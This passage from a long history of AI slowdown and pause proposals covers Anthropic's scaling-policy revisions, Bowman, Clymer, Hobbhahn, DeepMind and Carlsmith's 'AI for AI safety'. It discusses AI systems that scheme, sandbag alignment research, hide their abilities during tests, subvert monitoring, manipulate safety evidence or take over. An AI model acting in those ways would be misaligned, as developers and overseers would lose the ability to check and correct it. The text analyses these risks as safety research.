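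Manheim did not demand that developers stop immediately, because nobody could yet enforce a stop. He proposed a pause that would start in about two years and last until there was a treaty. When the anonymous researcher argued for making the pause conditional on tests, Manheim replied that this seemed fine. He expected models to reach the remaining warning signs in less than two years, in which case the researcher's pause would begin before his own.

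## 2023–2026: Anthropic's conditional commitments and other written plans

Two weeks before the open letter calling for a six-month pause, Anthropic published an account of its strategy that allowed for a halt to AI progress only if alignment turned out to be very hard. That September, the company adopted a policy requiring it to stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind.

### Three cases for how hard alignment is

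Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) sets out three cases and what the company would do in each. In the optimistic case, existing methods such as training with human feedback are already largely good enough, and Anthropic would worry more about misuse and economic disruption. In the intermediate case, AI could cause a catastrophe but a large scientific effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for safe ways to train powerful systems and spread those methods to other developers. In the pessimistic case, nobody can control a system much more capable than people. Anthropic would then collect evidence of this and try to persuade the world's institutions to stop anyone from building one.

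Anthropic wrote that in a "near-pessimistic" scenario it might put its efforts into safety research "and halting AI progress in the meantime". It did not say how long the halt would last. A discovery about how hard alignment is would trigger the halt, whereas most plans for a late slowdown would start it when AI reaches some level of ability.

Anthropic admitted that this discovery might come suddenly and be hard to recognise. A model that only pretends to be aligned would pass the same tests as one that is, so the worst case could look like the best until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic hoped to eventually tell the two apart through interpretability, the study of what happens inside models. It said that until it had enough evidence, it should act as if the pessimistic cases might be true.

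Like Christiano and OpenAI, Anthropic expected people to need AI help to judge very capable models, and it thought AI systems might partly have to supervise themselves. It had already used Constitutional AI, a method in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Anthropic also said that more honest models would be more useful as assistants in alignment research. The role of assistant was smaller than the one OpenAI gave its planned automated researcher four months later.

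Anthropic said it had to build frontier models itself because some of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level. It could cite some restraint, since it trained the first version of its model Claude in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before releasing it. But a company that needs frontier models for its research also has a continuing reason not to stop. Matuschak, in *Anthropic*, found the document unpersuasive because it never discusses incentives, although founders, funders and employees would all gain from going faster. *What could be more topical on the EAF* argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early investors and staff the impression that it would release only "second-best" models. The company later released several models that it described as advancing the frontier.

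### How the scaling policy was meant to work

In the same document, Anthropic promised to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain level only if it could meet safety standards. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, did this in four steps:

1. Anthropic names a capability that would be dangerous, such as helping people with little expertise to make a biological weapon.
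2. It designs easier tests that a model should pass before it has the dangerous capability itself.
3. It lists the safeguards that a model with that capability requires, including protection against theft.
4. If a model gets there first, Anthropic stops training more powerful models, or holds back their release, until the safeguards are ready.

The policy grouped models and their safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). The models of 2023 were at ASL-2. The system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" when safety work falls behind, according to a passage quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

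Nick Joseph, a cofounder of Anthropic and its head of training, explained the tests in a 2024 interview. To see whether a model might spread across the internet by itself, Anthropic checked whether it could copy itself to an undefended machine or retrain another model to contain a simple backdoor. Anthropic treated a 50% success rate as a warning sign. A developer can reward a model whenever it succeeds, so raising a success rate from 10% to 70% is often easier than raising it from 0% to 10%. Anthropic planned to repeat the tests whenever "effective compute", which counts both computing power and better algorithms, grew fourfold.

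Joseph liked that the safety teams now had a deadline and would hold up a product that brought in revenue if they missed it. His main worry was that testers might fail to bring out an ability in a model that someone else might then find. He would have preferred outside auditors but thought no established body could do the job yet.

### Are such policies pauses?

Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the policy, defended the approach in an October 2023 post, *RSPs are pauses done right*. He argued that anyone who wants a pause rather than a permanent stop must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should therefore press companies to write that condition into their scaling policies. Like the anonymous researcher, he thought companies would accept limits on future models more easily than limits on current ones. He added that governments could later make the best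 policies compulsory. He sympathised with people who wanted to stop altogether but did not think stopping was realistic yet.

Christiano gave more qualified support the same month. He thought good policies could greatly reduce the risk, and that even Anthropic's early version made a pause more likely if the company could not get its safeguards ready in time. He considered the danger in 2023 low enough that a company could defensibly continue if it had a good plan for detecting and responding to greater danger. But he wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation, because some developers would not adopt them and nobody would properly oversee those who did. He said he would have had serious reservations about the policies if he had thought they made regulation less likely. He believed a long, well-enforced global pause that also covered chip production would reduce the risk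 further, but he did not want it to be the only option because it would be costly and politically very difficult.

Hubinger's argument depends on the conditions staying the same until a model meets them, but a company that sets its own conditions can change them.

### Thresholds that moved

In the first revision, in October 2024, Anthropic changed one of the original triggers for stricter safeguards, a model's ability to survive and spread without human help. Anthropic made this ability a "checkpoint" that would lead to more tests, because it had decided that the ability, at the level first described, did not need the stricter standard. The company also stopped requiring a sixfold safety margin between its tests and the dangerous capability, because it did not know how to measure such a margin reliably.

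Anthropic's review of its first year under the policy reported several small failures to follow it. One set of tests was three days late, and some tests left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, such as letting it try several times. Anthropic judged the added risk minimal. Leaving out these techniques still matters for a trigger based on tests, because a model that could have passed may appear to fail.

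The same revision added a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In March 2025 Anthropic split that threshold in two. A model would reach the lower one, AI R&D-4, if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, and the higher one if it could dramatically speed up AI progress. Once a model reached AI R&D-4, Anthropic would have to identify the main dangers from misaligned goals and explain how it had dealt with them.

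In May 2025 Anthropic could not rule out that its new model, Claude Opus 4, needed ASL-3 safeguards against helping people make weapons, so it added them and released the model. This is the best evidence in the policy's favour, because the threshold had given the company a reason to build safeguards early, as Joseph had hoped. It does not show that Anthropic would have stopped if it had lacked the safeguards. Eight days before the release, the company had also narrowed the security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders.

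The research threshold, AI R&D-4, proved harder to apply. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached it, but wrote that ruling it out required judgements "more subjective than we would like". Anthropic published a sabotage risk report for the model anyway.

### The duty to stop becomes conditional

Two weeks later, Anthropic replaced the whole policy. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call this the most significant update so far. The new policy dropped the commitment to pause, whatever other companies were doing, if Anthropic lacked the safeguards needed to keep risk acceptable.

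The July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company also cited "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation. People had raised the same collective action objection to a voluntary pause in 2023, and Anthropic had accepted that drawback in its original policy.

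Karnofsky, by now at Anthropic, led the rewrite and had pushed for it for about a year. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy and had said it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He conceded that people could easily have thought Anthropic was committing to pause even if others did not, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. One commenter replied that Anthropic employees had never described the commitment as depending on other companies, and that the policy could have said so if that had been the intention. The commenter considered the change "massive".

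In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic now relied on arguments that seemed reasonable to Anthropic itself. He still thought withdrawing a promise openly was more honest than breaking it quietly later.

A smaller duty to delay survives in an appendix. It applies to a "highly capable" model, meaning one that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research, and covers two situations:

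| Situation | What Anthropic must do |
|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind | Delay as needed until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |

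Anthropic says it would also "strongly consider" pausing in other circumstances. But it is not required to stop when a careless rival is close behind, which is the situation a race is most likely to produce.

The first row is in effect what Alexander called a surgical pause, triggered by AI's ability to do AI research. The 2023 policy required a pause in more situations, and that pause would have lasted until the safeguards were ready, no matter how far ahead rivals got.

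### What counts as automated research

Under the July 2026 version, AI crosses the research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if AI progress has become twice as fast, plausibly because of automated research, and seems likely to accelerate further.

The policy illustrates the second test with a year in which computing power for training triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these make a ninefold gain:

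3 × 3 = 9

Twice the rate of progress means two such years in one:

9 × 9 = 81

This is far more demanding than making researchers twice as productive. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold for the combined gain to reach 81-fold. Algorithms ordinarily take three years to improve that much, so AI would have to triple the speed of algorithmic progress, the part of the work it can affect most directly.

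Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July. The July revision excluded the case where AI tools greatly speed up research but progress is otherwise slowing, so the overall pace stays the same, because that trend might continue. Anthropic wants to detect the start of dramatic recursive self-improvement, and says this has "proven difficult to operationalize".

For models past the threshold, the policy recommends that developers make a strong case for safety, including evidence that the models have no dangerous goals. It warns that by then AI systems may be doing much of the research behind that case and may be able to manipulate the evidence. Anthropic recommends this standard for the whole industry but does not promise to meet it alone. Its own plans include keeping records of all critical development work and having AI search them for suspicious behaviour by people or models.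 Its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve any decision to go ahead largely because other companies' models are dangerous anyway.

### The threshold arrives

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic told US regulators that it had met the threshold. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had seen from current ones. A document on its new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, says that the model itself had probably not met the threshold, which Zinner points out is compatible with what Anthropic told regulators.

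METR, which tests AI models and helped to develop the idea of scaling policies, had just reviewed Anthropic's evidence on automated research. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed an early-warning threshold.

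Anthropic's duty to delay now depends on its lead. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, thinks the company's real plan is to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and use its lead to do alignment research. CA23 expects that lead to be less than a month, which Anthropic could hardly call significant, so the duty might never apply. Nearly four months passed between METR's possible warning sign and Anthropic's announcement, so a company that is slow to recognise the trigger could use up its whole lead before it begins to slow down.

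On 2 December, Anthropic still listed the July version as current. Amodei presented the delays he announced in November as voluntary. The company was working on a policy framework for the pace of AI development. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026) describes the framework as a possible addition to rules about releasing dangerous models.

### Bowman's checklist

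The scaling policy says when Anthropic might have to hold back, but little about who would do the safety research. Sam Bowman, who led a safety research group at the company, addressed that in *The Checklist*, a personal essay from September 2024. He thought that AI able to replace people in any job they can do remotely, including AI research, would probably arrive this decade if it was possible at all. He divided the work into three periods:

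1. In the first, models fall short of that level and people do most of the safety work. They need ways to align the first human-level systems well enough to use them, and to keep those systems harmless if the alignment fails. They also need much better security. Bowman thought that staying close to the frontier was perhaps Anthropic's top priority in this period, subject to the scaling policy, because a company without frontier models would have little chance to contribute.
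2. Bowman called the second period "Making the AI Systems Do Our Homework". Models begin to match people at remote work but are not yet far beyond them in most fields, and people can still roughly follow what they do. AI systems take on much of the remaining safety research, including how to align systems much more capable than themselves.
3. In the third, models are broadly superhuman. Bowman gave the company no tasks here, since it would be too late to recover from a major mistake and AI would do any remaining research better. Institutions with democratic legitimacy should be making the big decisions.

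AI therefore takes over safety work in the second period. Bowman expected that period to begin gradually but thought it could end abruptly if AI research sped up enough to cause an intelligence explosion. He also thought that any adequate safeguards for the third period would probably come from a surge of safety research by AI in the second. The length of the second period therefore matters a great deal, but the checklist has no step for extending it. The scaling policy could have extended it by requiring Anthropic to stop until it had safeguards for superhuman models, but the company removed the unconditional requirement 17 months later.

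### Three plans from 2025

Joshua Clymer, then a researcher at the nonprofit Redwood Research, came closest to planning a late slowdown. In *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* (January 2025), he borrowed Karnofsky's imaginary company, Magma, and proposed that it increase capabilities aggressively until AI significantly sped up AI software research. Until then, Magma would put most of its safety effort into preparation, such as warning others about the risks, improving security and getting ready to use AI for safety research.

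After that point, Magma would aim for one of three outcomes. It could hand safety research to AI systems that were more capable and more trustworthy than its human researchers. It could help bring about a long pause coordinated among developers. If it could do neither, it should give up its place at the frontier and use its remaining influence to make other developers more careful. Few companies would find the last option easy, especially after racing to reach the frontier.

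In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what developers should do if AI could replace a top researcher by 2027. He called existing lists such as Bowman's insufficient for what was at stake, and assumed that nobody would make a big theoretical breakthrough in time. He set developers two minimum goals: to prevent the theft of their models, and to ensure that the first AI that greatly speeds up alignment research does not work against them without their noticing or being able to stop it. For the second, he wanted them to keep models' written reasoning honest and readable, and to improve monitoring. These measures would make the first handover safer, but would not secure extra time for the research that follows.

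Google DeepMind designed its approach to work without a slowdown. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) thought it plausible that automated research would set off a runaway feedback loop, leaving people very little time to notice problems, so AI might have to take on more of the safety work. They also wanted methods that developers could quickly add to existing training, since powerful AI might arrive by 2030.

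DeepMind has two lines of defence. The first uses AI to help people judge a model's behaviour, so that DeepMind can train the model better. The second, in case the first fails, limits the model's access and monitors what it does, as if it were an employee who might be a spy. The approach assumes that abilities will not jump suddenly unless computing power or research effort does, so that developers can test their methods on each new system before building a much stronger one. But Shah and colleagues explicitly do not assume any limit on how much progress happens in a month. If AI made five years of gradual progress happen in five months, the steps might be as small as before, but people would have a twelfth of the time to check each one.

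| Plan | Trigger or turning point | Slowdown | Role of AI labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman, *The Checklist* | Models start to match people at all remote work | None scheduled; relies on the scaling policy | Does much of the remaining safety research, then all of it |
| Clymer, *Planning for Extreme AI Risks* | AI significantly speeds up AI software research | A long coordinated pause is one of three acceptable outcomes | Replaces human safety researchers once it is trustworthy enough |
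| Hobbhahn, *What's the short timeline plan?* | AI can replace a top researcher, perhaps by 2027 | Not among the minimum goals | Speeds up alignment research under close monitoring |
| Shah and colleagues, for Google DeepMind | None; the safeguards should be ready at any time | None assumed | Helps people supervise models, and takes on more safety work if progress accelerates |

### Where will companies put the AI labour?

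Michael Dickens, who writes about AI safety, doubted that companies would carry out plans like these. They already employ many human researchers but assign only a small share of them to alignment. He asked why, if it made sense to put most human-level AI on alignment, companies didn't do the same with their people. He expected them to divide AI labour as they divide human labour, so that safety would fall further behind. He predicted that the leading company would say it could not switch to alignment because its nearest rival was only a few months away, and would keep saying so until its AI was powerful enough to kill everyone. Dickens guessed that even if companies did follow the plans, the chance of everyone dying would be above 50%.

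A company could answer that today's models are much less dangerous than human-level ones will be, so it makes sense to build capabilities now and switch later. Dickens had some sympathy with this in theory, but he thought a company planning to put safety first at the critical moment should prove it by doing so already. OpenAI's treatment of its Superalignment team supports his view.

One reader replied that companies might not have to change the share of their resources that goes to alignment. If that share is 5% both before and after a company builds human-level AI, the amount of alignment research still grows enormously, just as the problem becomes harder and more urgent. Each extra AI worker might also help safety research more than capability research. A lack of computing power for experiments holds back capability research, and extra workers cannot fix that, but a lack of people may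 be the bigger limit on safety research.

Suppose researchers spend half of a capability project waiting for experiments to run, but only a tenth of a safety project. If AI makes all the other work ten times as fast, a capability project that took 100 days now takes 55, and a safety project that took 100 days now takes 19. Capability research is then less than twice as fast as before, while safety research is more than five times as fast.

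The real difference may be smaller, because a lot of safety research also needs large experiments on frontier models. The reader accepted that the plan might still fail. They thought a pause of even a few years at roughly human level would "massively improve the situation", but considered such a pause unlikely.

Outsiders could check part of Dickens's prediction if companies published how they used their computing power. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes this as one of three regular measures, along with how much AI research is done by AI and how well people oversee it. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators inside the company monitor the figures. A fall in the share of computing power used for safety would then be visible while there was still time to object.

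## 2025–2026: Joe Carlsmith's "AI for AI safety"

In 2025, before he joined Anthropic, Joe Carlsmith began a series of essays on how to solve the alignment problem. One of them gives the name "AI for AI safety" to a strategy that OpenAI, Bowman and Clymer had each described differently. Carlsmith uses the name for any plan that relies on advanced AI systems to deal with alignment, without requiring people to make a radical breakthrough first. He also suggests at which level of capability it might be best to slow down.

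### Three security factors

Carlsmith uses a simple model of a single developer. Its capability frontier is the most capable AI it has built so far, and its safety range extends up to the most capable AI it could build safely. If the frontier moves beyond the safety range, the developer may lose control. Three "security factors" help to prevent this:

- Safety progress is the ability to make more capable AI safe, which extends the safety range.
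- Risk evaluation is the ability to measure and forecast how dangerous each step would be.
- Capability restraint is the ability to hold back or redirect AI development when going on would be too dangerous.

AI labour could improve all three. He considers automated alignment research the most important use. AI systems were already doing small parts of it in 2025, such as grading other models' answers and reading their written reasoning for signs of cheating. They could also do the kind of protective work on Cotra's list, such as proving mathematically that important software is secure.

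AI systems could help evaluate risk by running tests and criticising a developer's argument that its model is safe. Forecasting is a promising task for them because developers can eventually check forecasts against what happened, which provides a clear training signal.

AI could help with restraint too, by finding deals that human negotiators have missed or helping design chips that let countries check how others are using them. It could also help enforce an agreement by military means, which Carlsmith calls one of the scariest applications. In a later essay, Carlsmith adds that restraint is probably harder to speed up with AI labour than alignment research, because restraint depends on the decisions of people and institutions.

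Carlsmith thinks no single use of AI has to save the world, because many people and AI systems could achieve the same result through many smaller improvements. He calls this "a pivotal act by a thousand cuts". MIRI, by contrast, had looked for one decisive task for a limited AI.

### Two feedback loops

The capabilities feedback loop is another name for recursive self-improvement. In the safety feedback loop, people use AI systems safely to strengthen the security factors, which lets them safely use more capable systems to strengthen those factors further. Carlsmith wants the safety loop to either outpace or restrain the capabilities loop.

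Suppose a developer's best model is at level 5 on some scale of capability, and it knows how to keep models safe up to level 6. Without AI labour, people can raise both by one level a year. If AI labour triples the pace of capability research but does nothing for safety research, both reach level 6.5 after six months, and from then on the developer is building models it can't keep safe. If AI labour triples the pace of both, the developer keeps its margin of one level. It could also hold its models at level 6 for a while and let the margin grow.

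However, holding back AI development limits safety research, because the AI systems doing the research stop improving when frontier development stops. They can still do a lot of work at their existing level, but a complete halt will not produce a more capable researcher if the remaining problems need one.

### The sweet spot

Carlsmith describes a range of capability that he calls the "sweet spot" for AI for AI safety. AI systems in this range are capable enough to radically improve the security factors, if developers can get them to do the work, but they have no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the precautions people have taken.

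An AI in the sweet spot could be safe even if it sought power, because monitoring, computer security and limits on its access would prevent it from taking over. Better precautions therefore widen the sweet spot, and AI labour can help provide them. The sweet spot may also differ from task to task, since AI might become useful for international coordination before it can do much alignment research.

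Carlsmith calls the region beyond the sweet spot the "spicy zone", where AI systems could disempower humanity and people have to rely on them not to. The danger within this zone grows as AI systems gain more and easier ways to take power, and as fewer of them would have to cooperate to do it. He expects that anyone who builds superintelligent agents will have to enter the zone eventually, because he doubts that restrictions alone can contain such agents. Developers would need to make enough progress on shaping AI systems' motivations before entering it.

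One strategy built around the sweet spot goes like this:

1. Reach the sweet spot, or create it with better precautions.
2. Stay there for as long as possible.
3. Learn how to get AI systems to use their full abilities on safety work.
4. Have them do a huge amount of it.

He describes the fifth and last step as "Hopefully things are a lot better after that."

The sweet spot refines Alexander and Stein-Perlman's case for saving delay until near the end by giving the slowdown a latest starting point as well as an earliest one. Anyone who slows down only after the sweet spot has passed will spend the extra time with systems that could already take over.

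Carlsmith does not consider this a decisive argument for waiting, partly because early restraint may make later restraint easier. He also thinks people are right to be sceptical of anyone who races "to the brink of destruction" while promising to brake at the last second, partly because racing creates momentum.

Opportunities to slow down might also disappear. *The Closing Window* (2026) examines which world events and changes in AI development could make it harder for governments to restrain AI later. For example, if dangerous systems came to need far fewer chips, inspectors would have many more places to watch. A government that saved all its effort for the sweet spot might then no longer be able to enforce a slowdown.

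### How automated alignment research could fail

In April 2025, Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research?* looked more closely at the use of AI labour he considers most important. The goal he sets is an AI that can safely do all the thinking involved in alignment research at least as well as top human experts, which is his version of Leike's alignment MVP. Building this AI can't be harder than building an aligned superintelligence, since an aligned superintelligence could do the same job, and he thinks it is probably much easier. People could keep checking the AI's work and step in when they saw a problem.

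He expects that an AI able to take over would also be able to do expert alignment research, partly because it would eventually have to solve the alignment problem for itself. If so, before any such disaster, somebody will probably have an AI with the ability to help. They could still fail to get enough good research out of it, for three main reasons:

- People may be unable to tell good alignment research from bad.
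- The AI may deliberately do poor work.
- Developers may not give the research enough time, computing power or effort.

They may also lack good training material, since alignment is a young field with few experts and few examples of excellent work.

### Judging the work and judging its source

Even an AI with no hidden aims can produce research that misleads people. It may tell evaluators what they want to hear, cheat on their tests, or produce work that nobody knows how to assess.

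Carlsmith distinguishes between judging an output and judging the process that produced it. To find out whether a string theory textbook is accurate, you could study string theory and check the book's claims, or you could look into the authors' reputations and other physicists' reviews. Most judgements combine the two. A detective may believe a suspect's alibi because it is detailed and consistent, and because the suspect doesn't seem capable of inventing it. The same alibi from a superintelligence would be much weaker evidence.

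This makes an AI's research harder to check than a colleague's, even if the two papers look equally good. Researchers usually have good reason to think a colleague is trying to do honest work. If they know less about an AI's aims, they have to examine its work more strictly.

AI assistants can help people judge outputs, but Carlsmith doubts that this help is unlimited. He imagines a large team of ordinary online workers trying to evaluate new string theory research. They might fail even if someone split the task into small parts and AI systems debated the important points in front of them. Evaluating an expert-level alignment researcher should be easier, because human experts would be checking work at about their own level.

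To judge the process, researchers can study how a model's behaviour carries over from tasks they can check to tasks they can't. Suppose they can check answers to physics problems at difficulty levels 1 and 2, but not level 3. They can train a model on level 1 and test it on level 2, which gives them some evidence about how it would do on level 3. OpenAI's weak-to-strong experiments were based on similar reasoning. Researchers can also examine the model's internals for signs of its goals.

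How much people need these methods depends on the kind of research:

| Kind of research | How people judge it | Example from alignment |
|---|---|---|
| "Number go up" | They see whether a clear measurement improves | Making a model flatter its users less often |
| Normal science | They use experiments, predictions and mathematics | Testing whether auditors can find a hidden goal in a model |
| Conceptual research | They think and argue about it | Analysing a danger that nobody can test yet |

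Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about automating normal science, because people have a good record of judging it. Alignment researchers also have an advantage over biologists, since they can change any part of a model and run experiments at computer speed. He is more worried about conceptual research, where experts often keep disagreeing, as they do in philosophy. He cites Yudkowsky, who complained that effective altruists had spent ten years arguing about whether to believe him or Christiano. Yudkowsky considered both men honest, and asked how people would do any better at judging arguments from AI systems that might be lying.

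Carlsmith proposes automating the testable research first, then using it to improve how people judge the rest. Researchers could plant subtle mistakes in philosophical arguments and see whether people who miss them on their own catch them with AI help. They could also keep new results in string theory out of a model's training data and ask physicists from other specialities to reproduce them with the model's help. For forecasting, they could ask a model about events after its training data ends.

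Carlsmith is cautiously optimistic that testable work of this kind is most of what people need to build the first expert-level alignment researcher, just as people might build an AI that can do physics without first making many physics discoveries themselves. But he expects the whole path to superintelligence to require research that people can't test at the time.

Nobody can safely test what a superintelligence would do with a real chance to take over. Carlsmith points out that experience can still support predictions about untested situations. Before handing his friend Bob a butcher's knife, for example, he can be confident that Bob won't stab him. But the analogy is less reassuring if Bob knows he is being watched and has a reason to appear harmless, and Carlsmith acknowledges that AI systems might subvert tests.

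Carlsmith takes some comfort in the fact that companies face many of the same problems when they automate capability research, which gives them commercial reasons to solve them. But a mistake in a safety argument could be catastrophic, whereas capability researchers may only waste a training run. Fields like biology have difficulties more similar to those of alignment research, but companies might automate them only late in an intelligence explosion, so the solutions could arrive too late for alignment.

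### AIs that do poor work on purpose

A scheming AI deliberately works against its developers to gain power. It might sabotage alignment research or hold back good ideas, which researchers call sandbagging. It might still do excellent capability research. Then success in automating other fields would be little evidence of whether people could trust the AI's work on alignment.

People would also have to check its work much more carefully. Carlsmith compares them to a manager who suspects that an employee is trying to make the company fail, rather than just seeking a good performance review. Scientists have a good record of finding errors in one another's work, but they have seldom faced such sabotage.

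He sees three ways to get alignment research done despite this danger:

- The first capable systems may not scheme. In April 2025, he thought it quite unlikely that existing models were actively scheming. If expert-level systems arrived soon, they might be similar to those models. Many research tasks also don't require an AI to have long-term goals.
- Researchers may learn to detect and prevent scheming, with help from AI systems that can't yet do the whole job.
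- Developers may be able to get useful work out of a schemer by restricting it tightly and checking everything it produces.

Carlsmith says the last option "should scare us". If developers seemed to be heading towards it, he would first look for another plan, such as slowing down. If they did use it, he would want them to stop as soon as they knew enough to rule out scheming. The option would work best for research with testable results, where people could rely less on the AI's honesty.

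### Why AI labour still needs time

Carlsmith, by then working at Anthropic, returned to slowing down in an essay of 19 March 2026. He argues that even if AI systems do all the alignment work, it still matters how long they have. If alignment would take human researchers 30 years and AI made the work ten times as fast, it would still take three years. If an intelligence explosion led from expert-level AI to superintelligence in one year, developers would need another two years.

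Carlsmith thinks people who oppose restraint often avoid admitting that, in some realistic situations, humanity might survive only by slowing AI development. If they admit this, their position for those situations amounts to "our plan is to die". He wants people to build the means to slow down even if they don't yet know whether they will need them.

He also questions the common belief that rivals will always have a reason to race. In his example, two countries could each build superintelligence. The risk of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the other country does, and 10% if neither rushes.

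If a country expects the other to rush, it has a reason to rush too, because getting there first reduces the risk from 60% to 50%. But if it expects the other to hold back, rushing raises the risk from 10% to 50%, which most countries would probably not accept for the sake of winning. So each country does best by doing what it expects the other to do, and mutual restraint can be stable if each expects the other to hold back. This fails if one government doesn't believe the risk is real, because it will rush whatever the other does. It may also fail if neither can tell whether the other has stopped.

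Carlsmith thinks a large group of countries could plausibly hold back dangerous AI for at least a few years by controlling chips. He is much more doubtful that they could do so for decades, because research on better algorithms is hard to monitor. He expects the first few years to be the most valuable for alignment anyway.

### What restraint could cost

Carlsmith is most worried that international restraint would concentrate power. A national regulator can restrain companies without owning any AI itself, but rival countries have no neutral authority to restrain them. They might have to merge their AI projects, or one country might use military superiority to make the others comply. Making sure that nobody was secretly improving algorithms could also require frightening levels of surveillance.

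Democracies might lose ground to authoritarian states during a slowdown, and Carlsmith thinks people concerned about AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this. Other dangers would continue during the delay, as Alexander had warned. A badly designed slowdown could also cause a political backlash without making anyone much safer.

Carlsmith still supports serious efforts to make restraint possible. But he accepts that these costs could outweigh the benefits of a particular slowdown even while a significant risk from misaligned AI remains. He works for a company that a slowdown would hold back, which is a reason to examine this part of his argument carefully. He also thinks it would be reasonable for the law to demand far more of companies than it did when he wrote, by barring them from certain steps until a neutral body has certified that they meet clear safety standards.

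### Does a safe and useful window exist?

Wentworth, who had earlier argued that people can't delegate problems they don't understand, found the framework unconvincing. In comments on Carlsmith's essay, he said that it mapped the debate about AI for AI safety well, but not the problems that future AI systems would actually pose. The essay sorts the objections people make, and Wentworth saw no reason to expect real failures to fall into the same groups.

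He also criticised the underlying model. He argued that the safety range could mean either what a company could build safely if it did everything right or what it could manage with its actual staff and organisation, and that the two may differ greatly. He added that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within its safety range. Carlsmith accepted that he might be relying too much on the existing debate, but replied that his series acknowledged several of these simplifications and asked Wentworth which important considerations the essay had missed.

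These criticisms matter for anyone who wants to use the sweet spot as a trigger for slowing down. AI abilities are uneven, so a model could become dangerous at hacking before it was good at conceptual research. The same model might be in the sweet spot at a company with excellent security but beyond it at a careless rival. Confirming that a model had no way to take over would also be hard, because a scheming model might hide its abilities during tests.

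Yudkowsky and Soares doubt the plan for a more basic reason. As Carlsmith describes their 2025 book, they think alignment needs researchers smarter than today's human geniuses. This strengthens the circularity objection to OpenAI's plan, because people would have to trust an AI smarter than those geniuses to do the work before anyone had solved alignment.

The post *alignment bootstrapping is dangerous* objects to relying on methods that nobody has invented yet when failure would be catastrophic. It compares the plan to a space agency that wants to reach the moon before anyone has discovered metalworking. The agency's rockets are wooden, and rocket fuel would burn them up. Its engineers have no theory of what material would survive, but they say they are making good progress because they have moved from maple to oak.

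The main reply, as Christiano and Leike had argued, is that AI systems can do a lot of useful work before they can solve alignment by themselves. With that help, people would only have to align an AI just capable enough to take over the research.

Partial help may not be enough, though. If the remaining problems need a few very deep ideas, thousands of extra experiments might not produce them. Carlsmith admits that there may be no sweet spot, or that developers may pass through it too quickly to benefit. His claim that an AI able to take over could also do expert alignment research doesn't rule this out, because both abilities might arrive almost together. But he thinks it would be extremely foolish to give up on what he calls "the most powerful tool in the toolbox" before anyone has made a serious attempt to use it.

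How long the sweet spot lasts also depends on the pace of AI development. If it covers two years of progress at the usual speed, developers moving ten times as fast would pass through it in about ten weeks. Slowing to the usual speed would restore the two years, but only if developers recognised the sweet spot within those ten weeks.

Carlsmith expects automated research to help show how dangerous more capable systems are, even if no AI can safely solve alignment. People who want a long ban would also need that evidence to persuade governments to agree to one.

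## 2025–2026: estimates of when to slow and for how long

Carlsmith described the range of capability in which a slowdown would help most, but he did not work out how long it should last. Two others came closer to giving figures. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at Redwood Research, set out four plans that assume different amounts of political will to slow down. In 2026 Bostrom built a mathematical model of how long to wait before launching superintelligence.

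The scenario AI 2040, published in 2026, uses the same four labels. In *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, Zvi Mowshowitz summarises them roughly as follows:

- **Plan A:** The United States and China agree to slow down. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview about the plan, describe about a decade of slower development.
- **Plan B:** The United States sabotages rival projects to gain time.
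- **Plan C:** The leading developer uses up its lead on safety.
- **Plan D:** Developers race to superintelligence.

Mowshowitz thinks the world is still mostly on Plan D. Greenblatt calls Plan A the best plan anyone has written up, but doesn't expect it to happen.

### Plan C: a lead of one to twelve months

Plan C is the version of a late slowdown that one company could carry out alone. *Distillation of the ai2040 alignment roadmap* explains it in detail, based on a rough draft written to accompany AI 2040. The draft assumes that a responsible company is in front, that rivals will overtake it within one to twelve months if it stops, and that its leaders would accept a delay of several months. The company then goes through four phases:

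1. It prepares until AI makes its research staff about three times as productive.
2. It keeps building stronger models while AI does more and more of the safety work. From this point, models may be capable enough for scheming to cause serious problems.
3. It pauses once its models have enough general ability to automate both AI research and the continuing work of keeping AI safe. It spends most of its lead here.
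4. It hands over to the AI systems, which then build their own successors and make the strategic decisions. They need the rest of the lead to do this carefully.

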